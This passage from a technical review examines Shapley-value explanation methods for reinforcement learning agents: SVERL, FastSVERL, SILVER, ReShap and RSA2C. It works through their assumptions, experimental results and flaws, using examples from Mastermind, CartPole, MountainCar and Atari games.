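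The explanations also depend on how one assumes an agent would act when features are missing. The extension illustrates this with two agents at the first road junction, which both turn right when they see the whole sign. Agent A reads only the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. Agent B can use either the direction or the distance. The direction gets 0.5 and the distance 0 for agent A, while each gets 0.25 for agent B. SVERL's averaging always gives agent B's values on this road, even if the agent's network ignores the distance, because the distance reveals the direction.

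This is the same problem as in the copied-feature example. Beechey and colleagues reply that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some extent, so an unused feature is rare. But SVERL would split the credit equally even if the network relied only slightly on the distance. The framework also allows marginal removal, which avoids the problem.

The assumption matters even more for outcomes, because the imitation agent's choices affect what happens next. SVERL hides the features each time the agent returns to the state, and the agent doesn't remember its earlier attempts. In state 1 of the second gridworld, an agent that sees neither feature goes North six times out of seven and hits the wall. It then chooses again with the same probabilities, so it needs seven attempts on average to leave. If SVERL hid the features for the first move only, the contributions of x and y would fall from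 4 and 2 to about 0.76 and 0.10, and x would matter about eight times as much as y instead of twice as much.

The imitation agent also takes no precautions. A taxi driver who had lost track of the taxi's position would avoid attempting a pick-up, because a wrong attempt carries a large penalty. The imitation agent's averaged policy attempts one as often as the real agent does in the matching states. Beechey and colleagues found that the features which prevent these attempts made the largest positive contributions. An outcome value therefore measures how much a feature helps this imitation agent, which may be more than a cautious agent would lose without the feature.

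*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) points out a different limitation of outcome explanations. A feature can get zero even though the environment's dynamics depend heavily on it, if seeing it doesn't help the agent make better decisions. Suppose a car always drives at the same speed, whatever the weather, and crashes more often on ice. Seeing the ice doesn't change what the car does, so ice gets an outcome contribution of zero, whereas the prediction explanation would give it a negative number. The zero is correct, and could even be useful, because it shows that this agent gains nothing from information that a better agent would use. But reading it as evidence that ice doesn't affect the car would be a serious mistake.

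Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return with a measure of any behaviour the user wants to understand. For tailgating, the measure could be the average probability that a car doesn't slow down when close behind another vehicle. Shapley values would then show how much seeing each feature adds to the tailgating. The researchers describe how to adapt SVERL for this but haven't built the adapted version.

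Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL can't explain why an agent prefers one action to another. This is only partly true, because linearity lets us subtract a feature's contribution to one action's probability from its contribution to the other's. At the second road junction, the direction adds 0.25 to the probability of turning left and subtracts 0.25 from the probability of turning right, so it accounts for 0.5 of the gap between them. This doesn't explain why left is the better choice. Shi and colleagues therefore explain the gap in expected return between the best action and an alternative, or the average gap over all the actions, which resembles the advantage used in the Atari benchmark. In SVERL's terms, this is still closer to a prediction than to an outcome, because it starts from a value function.

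All of SVERL's early tests used small problems. Rachum and colleagues note that the 2023 paper covered only problems with exact solutions and no neural-network policies, so it couldn't show how well the method works on the deep reinforcement learning agents that most need explaining. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) calculate the number of terms in an exact explanation as the number of coalitions times the number of states, which is more than 11 billion for the 4 × 4 Minesweeper board. A 5 × 5 board would have 512 times as many coalitions and far more states.

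## Shapley explanations for larger agents: learned estimates and simpler policies

The computation needed for an exact SVERL explanation at least doubles with every extra feature. One version of Mastermind with 36 features has about 69 billion coalitions and at least 280 billion states, so a single exact explanation could need about 2 × 10²² terms.

Beechey and Şimşek developed FastSVERL, which trains neural networks to estimate Shapley values. Other researchers have looked for a simple policy that behaves like the agent and that people can read.

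### Two networks and a correction

FastSVERL builds on FastSHAP, whose network returns all the attributions for an input at once. To explain behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent and record the states it visits.
2. Train a first network to predict the agent's action probabilities when some features are hidden. A value that never occurs in the environment marks each hidden feature.
3. Train a second network that takes a full state and an action and outputs one number per feature. For any coalition, these numbers should add up to the first network's estimate for that coalition minus its estimate with everything hidden.
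4. Add the same amount to every number so that the total is right.

The first network minimises the average of

$$\bigl|\pi(s,a)-\hat\pi(s,a\mid C)\bigr|^2$$

over visited states $s$, actions $a$ and coalitions $C$. This error can't reach zero, because states that differ only in their hidden features look identical to the network. Its best guess for a group of identical-looking states is their average, which is exactly the characteristic function for behaviour.

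The second network minimises the average of

$$\Bigl|\tilde\pi_s^a(C)-\tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a)\Bigr|^2$$

with coalitions drawn according to the Shapley kernel.

The road-sign example shows why the last step is needed. The car turns right at the first junction and left at the second, and passes both equally often. The first network gives a right turn a probability of ½ when the whole sign is hidden, and 1 when either the direction or the distance is visible at the first junction. The second network therefore has the lowest error when it gives each feature ½. These values add up to 1, but the true total is 1 − ½ = ½. The correction takes ¼ off each feature and leaves ¼, the exact Shapley value.

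Beechey and Şimşek prove that this always works for the states an agent visits if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the lowest possible error. To explain predictions, the same procedure uses the estimated return instead of the action probability.

### Outcomes, old records and changing agents

Outcomes are harder to explain because the worth of a coalition is the return of an agent that acts with the other features hidden. Each pair of a state and a coalition is a separate reinforcement learning problem. Even a small Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states has 256 × 53 = 13,568 such problems.

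FastSVERL trains one value network for all these problems. Its inputs include the agent's current state, the state to explain and the coalition. In the state to explain, the agent acts on the first network's averaged probabilities. The value network learns to match its estimate for each state to the next reward plus its discounted estimate for the following state.

The training data can come from new runs with features hidden, or from records of the agent's original training. In the small game, the old records led to faster learning. But they are useful only if they cover the situations an agent would get into with features hidden. If a car had always turned the correct way, its records wouldn't include what happens when it drives off the map.

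When the agent can't collect new data, even for explaining behaviour, FastSVERL learns from states visited under earlier policies. It weights each record by the probability of the recorded action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy in use when it was recorded. This reduced the error in the small game, though fresh data still gave better results.

It isn't clear from the published formula why the weights help. Suppose that in some state the old policy went left 30% of the time and right 70%, while the new policy goes left 90% and right 10%. The weights are 3 for left and 1/7 for right, and their average under the old policy is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1. The average is 1 in any state where the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new policy takes, so on average the weights don't give more influence to the states the new policy visits more often.

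FastSVERL can also update its explanation networks while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek tried this for predictions in the small game, with between 1 and 50 updates to these networks for each update to the agent. With 1 or 2, the error jumped when the agent suddenly improved, because the explanations still described its earlier policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed fairly low.

### Accuracy in small games and convergence in large ones

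In the small Mastermind game, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the estimates with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour and outcome characteristic functions and for the outcome Shapley values. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is minor when a wrong guess loses 1 point but would matter for a contribution of 0.25 to a probability. The Shapley values were less accurate when the characteristic functions were also estimated, because errors carried over from one network to the next.

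Another test varied the number of dimensions and squares in a grid. Training took longer as the number of states grew, but for a given number of states, extra features made little difference. This suggests that FastSVERL largely avoids doubling the computation with each added feature.

Larger Mastermind games were far too big for exact values. Beechey and Şimşek instead checked whether training settled down, over ten runs of each:

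| Features | States (at least) | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of updates hardly changed, although the largest game has thousands of times as many states as the smallest. A likely reason is that a trained agent visits only a small fraction of the possible boards.

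A network's error can level off while its estimates are still inaccurate. The first network's error should level off above zero, at an unknown level, so a poor network that has stopped improving can look like a good one. The second network's error measures only how well it fits the first network's estimates, which may be wrong.

One explanation from the largest game shows that accuracy is hard to judge by eye. The agent had to find a four-letter code of As, Bs and Cs. It had guessed AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and its next guess was CCCB. The explanation gave most credit to the second, third and fourth guesses and almost none to the first. Beechey and Şimşek considered this logical because the later guesses prove that the code has one B and three Cs, and they called the first guess redundant.

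The clue for AACA isn't redundant, because the later guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The clue was one letter in the right place and none misplaced, so the third letter must be C and the code must be CCCB. The agent may have ignored this clue and picked the right code anyway, or the estimate may be wrong. We can't tell which without the true Shapley values.

Beechey and Şimşek also found a way to explain behaviour without the first network. For each coalition, they draw one visited state that matches the known features and use the agent's action probability there as the target. A single draw is a very noisy estimate of the average, but the noise cancels out over many training steps. In the small game, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact characteristic functions. It may be harder to use in large games, where few recorded states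 will match a coalition that includes most of the features.

The FastSVERL paper reports no user study, so it is unknown whether FastSVERL's explanations help people understand an agent. The paper describes user studies and practical trials as essential next steps.

### SILVER: from Shapley values to a simple rule

Even exact attributions explain only one decision at a time. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, point out that such explanations don't let people fully predict or reproduce what an agent does. Their method, now known as SILVER, uses Shapley values to derive a simple rule that can replace the agent:

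1. Calculate the Shapley values of all the features in each visited state, using conditional removal.
2. Sort the states into as many groups as there are actions, so that states with similar Shapley values end up together.
3. Find points on the boundary between each pair of groups, halfway between their centres.
4. Look up the states that these points correspond to, and fit a linear formula to them.

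They tested it on two standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. One of the resulting formulas is

$$f=-0.5x-0.687v-1.09\theta-\omega-0.018$$

where $x$ and $v$ are the cart's position and speed, $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\omega$ is how fast that angle is changing. The rule is to push left if $f$ is positive and right otherwise. If the cart is still at the centre and the pole leans right by 0.1 radians, $f$ is −0.127 and the cart goes right to get under the pole. If the pole is already swinging back at 0.2 radians per second, $f$ is 0.073 and the cart goes left to slow the swing. Rules from three agents, each trained with a different algorithm, all got the maximum score of 500 in ten test episodes.

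In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The rule from one agent is to push left if $0.013x-v+0.0033$ is positive, which roughly means pushing in the direction the car is already moving, a sensible strategy. The formulas from the other two agents are $0.35x-v-0.3$ and $0.003x-v-0.12$. In the standard version of the task, $x$ stays between −1.2 and 0.6 and $v$ between −0.07 and 0.07, so both formulas are always negative. The car would always push right and never get out.

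Yet Li and colleagues report that these two rules did better than the original agents. The researchers may have rescaled the inputs, or the printed numbers may be wrong. A reader can at least find the problem with a calculator, which would be impossible with a neural network.

The contribution of the Shapley values is less clear. They add up to the action minus the average action, by the efficiency property. If left is 0, right is 1, and the agent pushes right half the time, they add up to +½ whenever it pushes right and −½ whenever it pushes left. Sorting the states into groups therefore recovers, at best, which action the agent took, which the records already contain.

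The approach also fails with more actions. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, explain that a state may then lie close to several groups, so distance no longer identifies the action. They kept the boundary points but labeled each one with the action the agent would take there. For Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, this produced 36 points, one for each pair of actions, which is very little data for fitting a rule with 16 features.

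### ReShap: copying the agent directly

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) dropped the boundary points. It records every state the agent visits over 1,000 episodes and the action it takes there, then fits a simple policy to all of these state-action pairs. This surrogate can be a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression.

ReShap still calculates SHAP values, but only to describe which features the agent relies on. It fits the surrogate without them, using ordinary policy distillation, in which a simple model learns to copy a complex one. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) also distils an agent into a form of logistic regression, without Shapley values. Its training gives extra weight to actions with a high advantage, to focus the copy on the decisions that matter most.

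Qian and colleagues tested ReShap on two Atari games and on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They used three training algorithms: PPO, DQN and A2C. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's:

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
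| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The A2C agents for the two Atari games are missing because they took the same action in every recorded state, so copying them was trivial.

Linear regression does badly because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the data support left and right about equally, the regression outputs a value near 2, which fires the main engine.

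The DQN results for LunarLander show that a surrogate that copies more of the agent's decisions doesn't always get a similar return. Qian and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. The decision tree had a fidelity of 78.0% but got less than half the agent's return, while the logistic regression had a fidelity of 73.0% and got almost twice the agent's return. Fidelity weights all states equally, although a mistake just before landing lowers the return far more than one high above the ground. Mistakes can also take the surrogate into states that the agent never visited, for which it had no training examples. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but a surrogate that gets almost twice the agent's return is not a faithful account of the agent.

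A surrogate is also only as readable as its inputs. For the Atari games, a neural network first turns the screen into 16 numbers, which are the surrogate's only inputs. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The agent chose the same action in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that reach this leaf.

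A reader can follow every step of this and still not know whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or chasing a pellet, because all the interpretation of the screen happens inside the network, which is as opaque as before. Qian and colleagues used a language model to describe the decision in words, but the description only restated which numbered features were above or below their thresholds. They acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning and hope to find more meaningful ones using models trained on both images and text.

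The method can produce readable rules when the inputs already have a clear meaning, as in LunarLander. There, the tree copied from the PPO agent first checks the craft's vertical speed and then its rotation. In one example, the craft is falling quickly and barely rotating, so the tree fires the main engine. The SHAP values also rank vertical speed as the most important feature for all three agents. But only the top three levels of the trees are published, and the returns in the table come from the full trees, which may be much harder to read.

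Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 people, using only the Ms. Pac-Man decision tree. Participants received feature values for four states, worked out which action the tree would choose, and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. This task mainly tests whether people can compare numbers with thresholds, not whether they understand the agent's strategy. The study also didn't compare the tree with any other type of surrogate.

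A more basic problem with the study is that the participants seem to have judged an older tree, so their answers provide little evidence about ReShap. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands. Nobody could have answered them using the tree in the ReShap paper, which starts with feature 13. The questions do fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's 2025 paper, which splits on those three features at values in the thousands.

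### Using attributions during training

Attributions can also help an agent learn in the first place. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called RSA2C. Like other actor-critic methods, it trains a policy (the actor) alongside estimates of how well that policy is doing (the critics). RSA2C calculates SHAP values for the estimated return and uses them to decide how similar two states are:

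$$\kappa(s,s')=\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\sum_i \tilde\phi_i\,(s_i-s'_i)^2\Bigr)$$

Here $\tilde\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, with a small positive minimum. The actor chooses similar actions in similar states, so it largely ignores differences in features with low attributions. The critic that supplies the SHAP values doesn't use these weights, because errors in the attributions could otherwise feed back into the estimates that produced them.

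On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pendulum upright and keeps it there, scores closer to zero are better. The averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| RSA2C, marginal removal | −139.8 |
| RSA2C, conditional removal | −141.9 |
| Same design with equal attributions | −693.1 |
| Same design without attributions | −719.0 |
| SAC, a standard method | −160.5 |
| PPO, a standard method | −204.8 |

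The abstract swaps the names of the two kinds of removal, but the equations show which is which. The choice between them hardly affected the score here. The lead over SAC is small compared with the variation between runs. SAC also reached the target score in about a third of the time, though on faster hardware.

The large gap between learned and equal attributions is good evidence that RSA2C benefits from weighting features by their importance. It doesn't show that the weights have to be Shapley values, because Li, Shan and colleagues didn't compare them with other ways of weighting the features.
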